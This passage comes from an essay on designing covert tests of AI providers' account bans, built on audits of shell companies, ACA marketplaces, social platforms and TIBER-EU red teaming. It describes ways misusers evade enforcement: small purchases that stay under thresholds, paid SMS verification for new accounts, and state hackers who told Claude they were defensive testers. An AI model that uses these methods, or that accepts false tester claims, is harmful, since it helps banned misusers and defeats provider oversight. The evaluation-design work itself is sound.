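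States repeat the survey every year, so it also produces a trend. *Synar's Success*, from SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, puts the national rate at 40.1% in 1997, 8.5% in 2011 and 9.6% in 2018. The survey and its penalty may have caused some of that fall, but the trend alone can't separate their effect from that of other changes in smoking over those years. The states also run the survey themselves and have a financial interest in a low rate. A provider that tested its own account enforcement would have the same conflict of interest.

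### Shopping for untraceable companies

The closest parallel to an AI provider's identity checks comes from the trade in shell companies, which exist only on paper. They have legal uses, but a shell company with an untraceable owner is also a good way to hide a bribe or fund terrorism. International standards therefore require the firms that set up these companies to identify their customers. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman investigated which firms follow this rule and why others routinely break it.

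They already had a hint from a smaller test. Sharman recalls in Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* that a firm in Belize had followed the identity rule, while a firm in Delaware had supplied a company without asking any questions. This was surprising because people usually think of small tropical states as the secretive ones, but one firm from each place is weak evidence about how firms in either country behave.

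The three researchers then repeated the exercise with more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, according to Griffith University's *Global Shell Games* (2012). The emails came from 21 invented people. Some were low-risk customers, while others had the profile of a money launderer, a corrupt official or a terrorist financier. The messages stressed a wish for confidentiality and asked what identity documents the firm needed, according to BYU's *No ID needed*.

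The researchers also varied what the customer appeared to know. In one version the customer mentioned the identity rule and attributed it to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standard, and to a professional body for anti-money-laundering specialists. In another the customer didn't mention documents. For each reply, the researchers recorded whether the firm offered a company and which documents it requested. A firm that followed the standard would have asked for notarised photo identification and scrutinised the high-risk customers.

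According to EGAP's summary, *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, 48% of all replies did not demand proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.

These are shares of *replies*, not of all firms approached. Suppose 100 firms get an email, 40 reply and 19 of those don't ask for proper identification. That is 48% of replies but 19% of the firms approached. Some of the silent firms may have recognised a crook and deleted the message, and others may never have opened it. A tester whose AI account keeps working similarly can't tell whether the provider noticed the misuse. The emails also measured only what firms *said* they would require, and a firm that asked for nothing in its first reply might still have asked for a passport before it filed the papers.

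The lower figure describes the industry, but the higher one would matter more to a criminal, because he can write to more firms. If each reply had an independent 48% chance of coming without a demand for proper identification, he would need about two replies on average to get one without that demand. The chance that five replies would all include it is 0.52⁵, or about 4%. So a rule that half of the firms obey may hardly slow down someone willing to send a few more emails.

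The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total to over 12,000 solicitations. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared the two rounds with a dataset of changes in countries' secrecy and anti-money-laundering rules to see whether stricter formal rules made untraceable companies harder to get.

Because a shell company is of little use without a bank account, the next study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), tested how banks and intermediaries respond to requests for anonymous access to the financial system. The researchers planned to set up companies with different risk profiles and assign them at random to thousands of banks. The profiles varied in the country of incorporation and in how much the email said about the rules the bank should apply. The researchers also planned to request accounts through the firms that sell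 shell companies. An AI provider whose model reaches customers through another company's app is in a similar position to a bank approached through one of these firms.

### False applicants who stayed

All of these tests end when the customer is accepted or turned away, or soon after. GAO, the auditors who tested the four chatbots, has also followed false customers after they were accepted, on the federal marketplace where Americans buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Many buyers get a subsidy, which the government pays directly to the insurer. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the marketplace and is supposed to check each applicant's identity, citizenship and income.

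GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results from the latest round. In October 2024, GAO sought health insurance for four invented people, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The marketplace approved all four, with subsidies of about $2,350 a month in total. For 2025, GAO applied for 20 invented people, including the first four. The marketplace initially approved 19, and GAO dropped the other application when the broker stopped responding. By September 2025, the marketplace had cancelled one person's cover because GAO hadn't sent the citizenship documents it asked for. The other 18 were still insured, with subsidies totalling more than $10,000 a month.

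The checks detected some of the problems but stopped none of the four applications in 2024. Two applicants failed the online identity step, as GAO had expected, and passed after sending counterfeit documents. The other two applied through brokers, whose software flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified. The brokers rang the marketplace's call centre, which helped them submit the applications anyway. A test that only counted flags would have given the marketplace a good score.

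The later checks were no better. The marketplace asked some of the 2024 applicants for more documents, but the deadlines fell after their coverage for the year had ended. In one case it confirmed an applicant's income based on documents that GAO had never sent. In 2016 GAO had similarly found that nearly all its invented applicants kept their coverage after sending false documents or none.

GAO warns that its results can't be generalised to everyone who enrols, and a confidence interval wouldn't fix that, because 20 hand-made applicants aren't a random sample of fraudsters. The results do show that someone with an invalid number could enrol and stay enrolled for months. The 18 are also censored observations, like accounts that outlast a test, because CMS could have removed them in October 2025. *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) still described GAO's investigation as ongoing.

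GAO's covert test had no honest applicants for comparison, so it can't show how often the marketplace would have thrown out an honest one. That question became pressing in 2026. Appleby (2026) reports in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans* that the government cancelled the plans of about 760,000 people in an anti-fraud effort, later reinstated some of them, and gave few details of how it had chosen whose plans to cancel.

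### What one contact misses

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their paired tests could not measure what happened after the first inquiry, when a customer applies, seeks a mortgage or negotiates a lease. In a later project for the US housing department, *Housing Discrimination Study Innovative Methodology Project*, Murdoch, Nisar and colleagues (2025) used records to examine one of these stages. They found that loans to Black borrowers took three days longer to close than loans to white borrowers. Records cover the whole process but are weaker evidence about causes. Ross points out that customers in market data may have gone to firms with different policies, whereas both testers in a pair take the same request to the same firm.

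A single contact also gives an organisation no history to find suspicious. CMS caught some insurance brokers because they had run 600 to 1,000 searches for customers in one day, or submitted more than 800 enrolments. None of GAO's invented applicants could have triggered that kind of alarm. AI providers look for patterns across conversations too, so a tester who sends one prohibited request from each of ten accounts may get through where Victor, who asks every day for a month, would not. To test how a provider treats a user like Victor, a tester has to keep an account active for weeks. Researchers who run invented accounts on social platforms also have to choose between brief contact and long-running accounts.

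The result also depends on how blatant the persona is. The housing testers were clearly well qualified, and PRRAC's *New report demonstrates persistence of housing discrimination* objects that many real renters are not. Turner and colleagues agree that this probably made discrimination look rarer than it is. In a test of bans, the same error would make the provider look better at catching misuse than it is, because a tester who breaks the rules flagrantly is easier to catch than a careful criminal.

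The best-known criticism of paired tests is that the two testers may differ in unmatched ways. One may be better educated or more at ease with estate agents, and the agent may respond to that instead of race. If the white testers as a group are more polished, running more tests won't help, because the same error recurs in every pair. Training and matching are meant to prevent this. Ross reports mixed evidence on whether such differences affected treatment in tests of employers, and says the housing evidence doesn't support the idea that they did. Turner and colleagues had coders judge how easily each tester's ethnicity could be identified from their name, voice and photograph. Minority testers who were easier to identify met more discrimination, as expected if agents were reacting to ethnicity, although this doesn't rule out every other difference between the testers.

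Written personas avoid much of this problem, because a firm that gets an email from an invented money launderer sees only text that the researchers control. An AI provider sees more than the text, so two accounts that send identical messages can still look quite different to it.

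## Invented accounts and purchased abuse on social platforms

Researchers who run invented accounts on social platforms often lose them to bans, and the reason for a ban can be hard to establish.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers study an online platform through user accounts they invent and run. Many of these audits examine what the platform recommends. The researchers give each account a set of habits, then let it browse and record what it sees. Bans are unintended and cut the data short, so the accounts must never attract attention. Other studies examine what the platform removes, and the ban or deleted post is the result. Their accounts must attract attention only for the misconduct being tested, which is harder to arrange.

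### Twenty bans for watching videos

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier studies of TikTok's recommendations. They opened new accounts with random names, email addresses and birth dates. Software logged in to each account through TikTok's website and scrolled through 250 videos, in four sessions about a day apart. The accounts ran in pairs that differed in one respect, such as their apparent country, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked videos or followed creators.

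One pair of accounts behaved identically to measure chance differences, much as two white testers do in a sandwich test of housing. The hashtags in their two feeds were 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in one of the earlier studies. The researchers also found that watching a video for longer now influenced recommendations more than following its creator, reversing the earlier result.

TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit, and the researchers later found that it had banned 15 more. In some countries, including Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the audit couldn't go ahead.

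These accounts had watched videos, and some had also liked videos or followed creators. Most of the 15 later bans were of accounts that had only watched. Mosnar and colleagues suspected that the bans were caused by their proxy servers, which make a connection seem to come from another country. Some of the proxies weren't in the country the supplier had claimed. They didn't prove that this caused the bans, but it would explain why TikTok banned accounts that did so little. TikTok also has good reason to look for automated accounts, since people use them for coordinated manipulation.

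The published scenarios and repeats add up to 42 accounts. If all 20 bans fell among them, TikTok banned nearly half. Providers can ban accounts for technical signs of automation, and such bans are not evidence that they detected misuse. In a covert test of a chatbot, the harmless control accounts therefore need to run on the same software and proxies as the violating ones.

Mosnar and colleagues also used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, so the gaps probably weren't a hidden penalty. Still, some scenarios may have tested an action that TikTok never registered. Someone covertly testing an AI provider could make similar requests to check which of an account's violations the provider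 had recorded.

### Paying someone else to break the rules

Since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga that NATO accredits but does not command, has tested how well social platforms remove fake engagement. Many firms openly sell likes, comments, views and followers in breach of platform rules, usually through fake accounts. The centre's researchers publish trivial posts from invented accounts, buy engagement for them and note which accounts deliver it. About a month later, they count what is left. They then report a sample of the accounts to the platform, as any user could, and check how many disappear.

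The first edition, *Falling Behind* (Bay and Fredheim, 2019), used 16 sellers and four platforms. *Social Media Manipulation 2020* (Bay, Dek and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the sellers to three reliable Russian ones and added TikTok. *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* (Bay and Fredheim, 2022) added the Russian network VKontakte. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) tried sellers in India and Nigeria, and *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) tried sellers in the US, Britain and Italy. The latest edition, which has the same title (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), used ten sellers and added Bluesky.

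| Year of test | Spent | Posts | Fake accounts identified | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Reported accounts that Facebook removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €300 | 105 | 18,739 | About 80% | 12% in three weeks |
| 2020 | €300 | 39 | 8,036 | Over 98% | 9% in five days |
| 2021 | €279 | 46 | 9,846 | Over 96% | 10% in five days |
| 2022 | €168 | 44 | 6,564 | Over 93% | 3% in five days |
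| 2024 | €58 | 44 | – | 86% | 6% in five days |
| 2025 | €252 | 126 | 30,011 | 43% to 100%, depending on the platform | Nearly 25% in five days |

(The 2025 report also gives €252 as the cost of a separate test of advertisements, so that figure is uncertain.)

The figures in the surviving engagement column depend heavily on what the researchers bought. In 2020, views made up 96% of the order, and platforms other than YouTube hardly ever removed them. Excluding views, just over 80% of the engagement survived. The 2021 report gives three survival rates: 96% for all engagement, 86% excluding views, and 92% averaged across platforms. All three are legitimate, but a reader who compares different measures from different years could see a trend that isn't there.

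The researchers' own accounts had the same problem as the TikTok auditors'. In 2019 Facebook suspended 80% of them, Twitter 66% and Instagram 50%, while YouTube suspended none. Bay and Fredheim traced the suspensions partly to browser cookies and particular network addresses, and they got accounts back by writing to customer support. In 2025, by contrast, the reason both platforms gave, inauthentic behaviour, matched the misconduct. Bluesky removed all the accounts the researchers had posted from, and X removed two of four. The removals came two months after the experiment began, so a four-week test would have recorded those accounts as still active.

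### Removal by platform

The figures below give the percentage of identified fake accounts each platform had removed by the end of monitoring. Monitoring lasted about six weeks in 2019, four weeks from 2021 to 2024, and five weeks in 2025.

| Platform | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 21% | 4% | 1% | 25% | 39% |
| Instagram | 14% | 7% | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| Twitter, later X | 35% | 55% | 26% | 50% | 82% |
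| YouTube | 11% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 55% |
| TikTok | – | 2% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| VKontakte | – | 71% | 50% | 2% | 96% |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 55% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of accounts in 2025, the highest rate so far. This average is unweighted across the seven platforms, so VKontakte's rise from 2% to 96% affects it heavily. Excluding VKontakte and Bluesky, the average rose from 18% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. The extra week of monitoring could explain part of that increase but is unlikely to explain all of it.

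The thirty thousand accounts aren't independent, so their advantage over a test with a few dozen is smaller than it looks. A platform that recognises one seller's stock can delete thousands at once. Sellers also use the same accounts for other customers, and in 2019 Bay and Fredheim found individual Twitter accounts that five or more sellers were using. When such an account disappears, the platform may have caught it promoting a cryptocurrency scam and never noticed the likes that the researchers bought. The figures therefore describe how long commercial fake accounts last, not how well a platform detects any particular purchase.

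Removing an account doesn't always undo what it did. In 2025, 70% of the fake engagement on VKontakte was still there after four weeks, although 96% of the accounts were gone. On Bluesky, all of it remained. Similarly, an AI provider that bans a scammer can't retract the messages that victims have already received.

A platform's own statistics are a poor substitute for this kind of test. TikTok reported preventing 16.6 billion fake likes in a single quarter of 2021, and Bay and Fredheim praised it for publishing more detail than its competitors. In that year's test, it removed 2% of the identified accounts. Both figures can be true because a count of blocked attempts grows when attackers try more often and excludes the attempts that succeed.

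Some editions also publish a half-life, the time it takes a platform to remove half of the accounts. For 2021, Bay and Fredheim give 25 days for Twitter, 251 for Instagram, 437 for Facebook and 999 for TikTok. The researchers had watched for only four weeks, so the longer figures must be extrapolations. A constant daily removal rate reproduces them fairly well. If a share *s* of accounts disappears in 28 days, then

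half-life = 28 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − *s*)

Instagram's 7.3% gives a half-life of about 256 days, but removal rates aren't constant. In 2021, VKontakte removed most of its accounts quickly and few after that. Small changes in a low rate also produce large changes in the half-life, which may partly explain why Facebook's figure for 2020 is 147 days in one edition and 647 in the next. The share of accounts that survived four weeks, or a survival estimate over the same period, is a safer measure.

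### Does reporting an account help?

In 2020 Bay and colleagues reported 499 accounts to the platforms. They knew every account was breaking the rules because these accounts had delivered what the researchers had bought. Five days later, 482 were still active. Whenever a platform explained its decision, it said the user had not violated its terms.

Even the 17 removals may have had little to do with the reports. Platforms were already removing about 0.4% of the identified accounts per day, so about ten of the 499 would have been removed in five days without being reported. The researchers suspected this too. Comparing the reported accounts with a random group of unreported ones would have shown whether reporting made a difference.

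In the 2025 results, X had removed 82% of the identified accounts on its own, but it removed only 2.5% of those the researchers reported. VKontakte had removed 96% on its own and then acted on 2% of reports. Selection probably explains some of this gap. The researchers reported accounts five weeks after the purchase, when X and VKontakte had already deleted the ones that were easy to recognise, leaving those their systems were bad at spotting.

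Platforms' enforcement sometimes looks more effective after a longer wait. When Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk rechecked the accounts reported in 2022, only 11% of those on X were still active, compared with between 82% and 95% on YouTube and TikTok.

The most useful comparison for AI providers arose by accident in 2025, when the researchers gave a sample of the manipulated posts to TikTok, the only platform that agreed to discuss the results. TikTok removed the fake activity from that sample, but similar activity stayed up on the posts it hadn't received. Its routine detection had missed activity that it could remove once someone pointed it out. An AI provider that deals efficiently with an approved tester's findings may likewise be missing the same behaviour among its customers.

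### Too small to notice

In response, platforms told the researchers in 2021 that they prioritize content likely to cause harm, that small purchases fall below their thresholds, and that their systems would catch the same activity on a larger scale. Twitter added that it had since removed 90% of the accounts that interacted with the test posts.

The researchers keep the experiments small and harmless. They choose apolitical posts, check that no real users engage with them, and limit their spending to avoid subsidising the sellers. In 2020 two US senators, Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy, let the researchers buy engagement on old, neutral posts to test whether platforms protect prominent accounts better. Buying comments in a live political debate would be a more realistic test, but it would interfere with the debate.

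Bay and Fredheim replied that manipulators have adapted to the thresholds by spreading their purchases over more accounts, posts and time, so that each purchase looks small. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk accepted in 2024 that their experiment had probably escaped notice because of its size, and they also concluded that an attacker could spread purchases out in this way. However, X removed half of the accounts in that test, so small purchases can be caught.

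The platforms' objection is right about how to interpret the result, but it doesn't excuse them. A low removal rate in these tests shows that platforms will mostly leave alone someone who works in small pieces, but not how they would treat a large political campaign. A covert test of an AI provider will face the same objection if its accounts commit a few mild violations, because the provider can reply that it saves its reviewers for dangerous cases. The tester can then claim only that accounts behaving that way survived.

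### Advertisements withdrawn before publication

Global Witness, a campaign group, tests platforms by submitting advertisements that clearly and seriously break their rules. It sets a future publication date for each advertisement and, if the platform approves it, withdraws it before anyone sees it.

In 2024 Global Witness and the digital-rights group Access Now submitted 48 advertisements to YouTube containing disinformation about India's election, and YouTube approved all of them. Global Witness had also run a test with researchers at New York University before the 2022 US midterm elections. In that test, TikTok approved about 90% of the advertisements, while YouTube rejected all of them and suspended the channel that hosted them.

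This design measures only whether the platform's review before publication stops a prohibited advertisement. Google raised this limitation in response to the Indian test, saying that an advertisement can pass an initial check and still fail a later one, and that the testers had deleted theirs before later reviews could take place. The objection is fair, but a later check would come too late for any voter who had already seen the advertisement.

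For AI services, the nearest equivalent to an approved advertisement is an answer to a prohibited request. Both show that one barrier failed, but neither shows how long a ban takes, because the tester stops before the platform has had much chance to act against the account. The channel suspended in 2022 gives some information about account enforcement, but the testers had not planned to measure suspensions or to try to rejoin the platform after one.

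Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues let their advertisements run in 2025 because the content was harmless. They bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up by hand for X. For €130 they got 206,234 views and 200 likes. They therefore tested whether a fake advertiser can run advertisements on a platform, while Global Witness tests whether a platform recognises prohibited content.

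### What another account costs

When a platform removes fake accounts, sellers pass the cost of replacing them on to their customers. The NATO centre therefore treats prices as a measure of how well a platform defends itself. In 2020 Bay and colleagues priced a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. It cost €11.12 on YouTube, €10.44 on Twitter, €8.41 on Facebook, €2.73 on TikTok and €1.24 on Instagram. By 2025 a single fake account cost about one euro cent on Instagram or X, 7 to 9 cents on YouTube, TikTok or Facebook, 12 cents on Bluesky and 72 cents on VKontakte. Bay and Fredheim had earlier attributed VKontakte's high price to its requirement that every new user register with a mobile phone number.

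Many services now check a phone number by texting a code to it, and sellers will receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of this service in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. The platforms include TikTok, Amazon and Spotify, according to the University of Cambridge. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 for X and Instagram, 11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 for Amazon.

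An AI provider that relies on a text message to keep banned users out uses the same check, though the price of passing it could differ for that provider's service. At 8 cents each, the phone checks for Victor's four returns would cost him 32 cents. He may also need a new payment card and a network address that the provider doesn't associate with his old account, and setting everything up takes time. The index is therefore a lower limit on what a return costs him, and it can't replace the ban evaluation, which measures how many hours the whole job takes.

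The price of fake accounts also changes for reasons unrelated to defences. Bluewin reports that it rises before national elections, when more people want them. Similarly, the price of an AI provider's accounts could double because its model had become more popular with scammers, even if the provider had not made it any harder for banned users to return.

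## Unannounced security tests, control teams and the separation of tests from real attacks

The researchers who bought fake likes didn't ask the platforms for permission. Security testers normally get permission from an organisation's senior leaders, then attack its systems without warning the staff who defend them. In a penetration test, they look for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. In a red-team test, they imitate a whole attack, including attempts to deceive employees or enter buildings.

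In *Technical guide to information security testing and assessment*, written for NIST, the US standards agency, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) distinguished overt from covert tests. According to the security firm Oneconsult, system administrators know about an overt test. In a covert test, the IT staff don't know, but upper management does and has agreed to it. The purpose of covert testing, according to the IT Law Wiki, is to find out how much damage an adversary could do. Covert testing is a poor way to list every weakness, because it doesn't cover every system or control.

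Management's permission has practical benefits. Somebody inside can stop the test, see which alarms went off and explain matters to the police.

### How European financial firms are tested

The Carnegie Endowment (2019) traces the European approach to the Netherlands, where a programme of attacks on financial institutions by hired red teams began in February 2016. An EU-wide framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), followed in May 2018.

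Authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but many large financial firms must now undergo this kind of test by law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires selected firms to be tested at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU, according to a European Central Bank guide (ECB, 2025). Firms can use TIBER-EU as a handbook for meeting those requirements.

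A test of a bank under these rules goes as follows:

1. **Preparation.** The authority notifies the bank, which appoints a control team and chooses a code name. Within six months, the bank's management approves a list of critical functions to test, such as payments. The control team sets objectives called flags, for example reaching a particular database.
2. **Threat intelligence.** An outside firm spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it. The head of the control team picks at least three attack scenarios, no more than one of which may rest on a speculative future threat.
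3. **Attack.** The testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks and report to the control team at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and records that it did so.
4. **Disclosure.** The control team tells the defenders that a test took place. The testers deliver their report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the defenders deliver theirs within ten.
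5. **Replay.** Within the same ten weeks, the two sides go through the attack and the defence step by step, and then explore what else could have happened. The bank later submits a plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the remedy and who is responsible for it.

Like housing researchers, the European Commission says tests are kept secret because staff who know about a test will probably be more alert than usual. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets no pass mark, but it allows the authority's test manager to refuse to recognise a test if its secrecy has been compromised.

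The replay helps reveal silent detection, which outside testers of AI services can't see. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that defenders search all their logs for attacks that the systems recorded but nobody detected. The defenders write their report after reading the testers' account, so they could easily overestimate what they had noticed. The guidance therefore asks for evidence such as incident ticket numbers and creation times.

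### What a control team does

The control team is the small group of people inside the organisation who know about the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping it as small as possible. It normally includes a senior executive and a few specialists, and may include someone from an outside supplier. The leader can expect to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase. The team needs to hear about any incident the defenders escalate, without being part of the defence.

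When the defenders notice the attack, they will probably treat it as real, and the control team should mostly let them. It intervenes if their response would harm the business or involve outsiders. The ECB gives three examples of uncontrolled escalation: defenders shut down critical servers, report the incident to the firm's supervisor, or file a police report. In such cases, the team leader should pause the test and deal with the problem while disclosing as little as possible. Intervening can limit what the testers learn. For example, if the control team keeps the servers running, the testers learn that the defenders decided to shut them down but not whether that would have stopped the attack.

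Deconfliction means checking whether suspicious activity belongs to the test or to a real attacker. The control team can wrongly let people treat the test as a crime, or it can mistake a real attack for part of the test. The second mistake is usually worse, so the testers log everything they do, and the control team can suspend the test if it discovers a real intrusion.

An official test manager oversees each test from outside the firm. In *Rob Wassink (DNB) on cyber testing*, an interview with the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), Wassink explains that the Dutch central bank's test team is separate from its supervisors. The team works in its own room, uses code names such as Golden Goat, and leaves the tested firm to report the results to the regulator. This separation encourages firms to be open about their weaknesses. DORA still requires firms to send the authorities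 their findings and their plans for fixing the problems.

### Alarms that nobody acted on

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed reports from tests of US weapons systems between 2012 and 2017. The Department of Defense's testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly every system they examined, mostly using simple tools. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day.

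The tests are more useful here for what they revealed about detection, which broke down at several different points:

| Where it broke down | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed | One team worked for several weeks without detection. Another was deliberately "noisy", and the defenders still didn't discover it. |
| Nobody read the record | System logs recorded the testers' activity, but operators didn't review them. One system had no written procedure for doing so. |
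| Operators ignored the alarm | An intrusion detector correctly identified the testers, but it was always "red", and operators had stopped reacting to it. |
| Operators found an innocent explanation | Testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack. Operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. |
| The response didn't work | Operators noticed the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. |

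Even accurate classifiers could leave misuse unreviewed for weeks if they flag more accounts than an AI provider's reviewers can examine. A test of the classifiers alone would miss this problem. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 accounts a day, reviewers pick 200 of them at random, and the other flags expire overnight. An account that the classifier correctly flags every day will wait an average of ten days for its first review, with a 23% chance that nobody will have looked at it after two weeks.

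When operators didn't notice an attack, the testers told them about it and then watched how they responded. A covert tester of an AI provider could do the same. If an account was still active at the end of the planned period, the tester could send the provider an anonymous tip and time its response. This would measure how the provider handles reports separately from how well it detects misuse on its own.

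Testers also found that organisations had left known weaknesses open. The owners of one system had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. This is a reason for AI providers to test again after they announce a patch.

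GAO's findings show how detection can fail but not how often, because GAO doesn't say in what share of tests each failure occurred. It also left out some details for security reasons. The systems were still under development, so their owners may have fixed some weaknesses before anyone used the systems in the field. The tests may also have missed a lot, because most lasted only a few days to a few weeks, and one team had just 41 hours.

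One defence official objected to measuring how long a break-in took, because a determined enemy could spend months on it and wouldn't care about a few days' difference. The objection is weaker when measuring how long a ban takes, because a misuser who keeps an account for an extra week gets another week of help from the model.

Many programme officials believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested. Others dismissed the results because the testers had received more information than an enemy would. The test organisations replied that real enemies have more time and money. OpenAI similarly pointed out that AISI's testers had advantages real attackers lack. A covert tester with an ordinary account has none of those advantages, so a provider couldn't dismiss the results on those grounds.

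Britain has its own programme of attacks on financial firms' live systems, called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* draws on 13 assessments, in which attackers used 469 successful tactics (about 36 per assessment). The count doesn't take account of failed attempts or of successes that defenders detected, so it isn't a failure rate. The problems included poorly tuned monitoring, which made it harder to detect attacks early, and helpdesks that did little to check who was calling. An AI provider's support desk could also undermine a ban if it restored accounts too readily. The NATO centre's researchers, for instance, got suspended accounts back by writing to customer support.

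### The arrests in Iowa

In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire Labs entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa as part of a test. The state's judicial branch had hired them and authorised physical tests at five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). Kennedy writes in *A Message of Support* that they set off the alarm on purpose to see how quickly the police would respond, and then waited.

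Six law enforcement officials told two security testers, DeMercurio and Wynn, that they were free to go, according to the plaintiffs' side in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). The two were jailed anyway, charged with burglary and held on $100,000 bail (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2020. *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (Security Today, 2020) attributed the affair to a miscommunication between local law enforcement and the judicial branch.

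The two men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000. De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but a settlement doesn't decide whether a state body can authorise a break-in at a county courthouse.

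The judicial branch could promise not to treat the two testers as burglars, but it couldn't promise this on the county's behalf. Telling everyone in the sheriff's office about the test would have made it impossible to measure their normal response time. One senior officer could have known about the test, let the others respond normally, and taken their call when they found the testers.

Similarly, an AI provider can agree to a test of its own service, but it can't give permission on behalf of a reseller, a cloud company, a card issuer or the police. Whether the provider's permission protects a tester under computer-crime law is a separate question.

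### Who should know about a test of an AI provider?

European financial firms already use control teams, stop procedures and joint replays. Applying them to account enforcement at AI providers is a proposal, as are the sealed account lists and corrections described below. There are three main options for who holds the secret:

| Who knows | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few senior staff at the provider | They can watch flags arrive, stop the test and hold back a police report | They want a good result and could warn the reviewers |
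| A government institute | The provider can't prepare for particular dates or accounts | The institute can't see the provider's flags or stop a police report by itself |
| Nobody inside the provider | No insider can leak the test or influence it | Nobody inside can authorise the test, stop it or recognise it before a police report |

The third option shows most realistically how a provider treats an unknown customer, but it is also the riskiest, and the tester may never learn whether the provider noticed anything. The first option gives the best view of what happened inside the provider, but it depends on the honesty of people whose company will look bad if the test goes badly.

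TIBER-EU combines inside knowledge with outside oversight. An AI provider could do something similar by agreeing to an unannounced test within the next 12 months. A government institute would choose the dates and open the accounts. One executive outside the provider's enforcement team could hold back a police report but wouldn't know which accounts were the institute's. Ideally, the institute would separate the people running the test from those who negotiate access to the provider's models, because the negotiators might hesitate to embarrass a company whose cooperation they need.

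### Sealed lists, stop signals and police reports

A tester could be tempted to leave out accounts that spoiled the result. To prevent this, the tester can record each account and its planned violations on a sealed list on the day the account is opened. Replacement accounts opened after a ban go on the list too.

A convenient way to seal the entries is to use a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of text that changes if even one letter of the text changes. The tester deposits a hash of each entry with an independent body and reveals the entries after the test, so that anyone can recalculate the hashes and check that nobody has changed the entries. Each entry should include a long random number. Without one, a provider that obtained the hashes could hash possible entries for every account on its system until it found a match.

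Before the tester reveals the list of test accounts, the provider should hand over a dated record of its flags, reviews and bans for the whole test period. That way, its staff can't look up the accounts first and then describe a vague suspicion as detection.

The provider and the institute must also each be able to send a stop signal at any time, after which the testers stop breaking the rules. This may reveal the test accounts, since the provider can look for suspicious accounts that all go quiet at once. Any account still open when the signal arrives is therefore a censored observation, and its covert test is over. If the provider sent the signal because it was about to ban the account, the tester should report that separately instead of treating the account as an ordinary survivor.

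Reports to the police need a quicker check. When a reviewer decides that an account should be reported for a credible threat, the provider records the decision and the time, and the executive asks the institute whether the account is on the list. If it is, the executive holds back the report without telling the reviewer why, and the decision counts as a result of the test. If it isn't, or if no answer comes within a few minutes, the provider sends the report. A false alarm wastes police time and could bring armed officers to a tester's door, but delaying a report about a real threat could get someone killed.

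The executive should check every police report in this way, not only those that look like tests. Otherwise reviewers would start guessing which accounts were tests. The provider can send the institute a coded account number, so the institute doesn't learn the names of ordinary customers.

Real attackers also claim to be testers. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive testing. Victor could say the same when he gets a warning. Reviewers should ignore such claims, because a genuine tester doesn't need to persuade them of anything. If a tester does have to prove their identity, they can reveal the random number for their account, which an impostor wouldn't know. Even then, the list covers only the planned violations, so a tester who used the account to run their own scam would be a misuser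 like any other.

### Cleaning up afterwards
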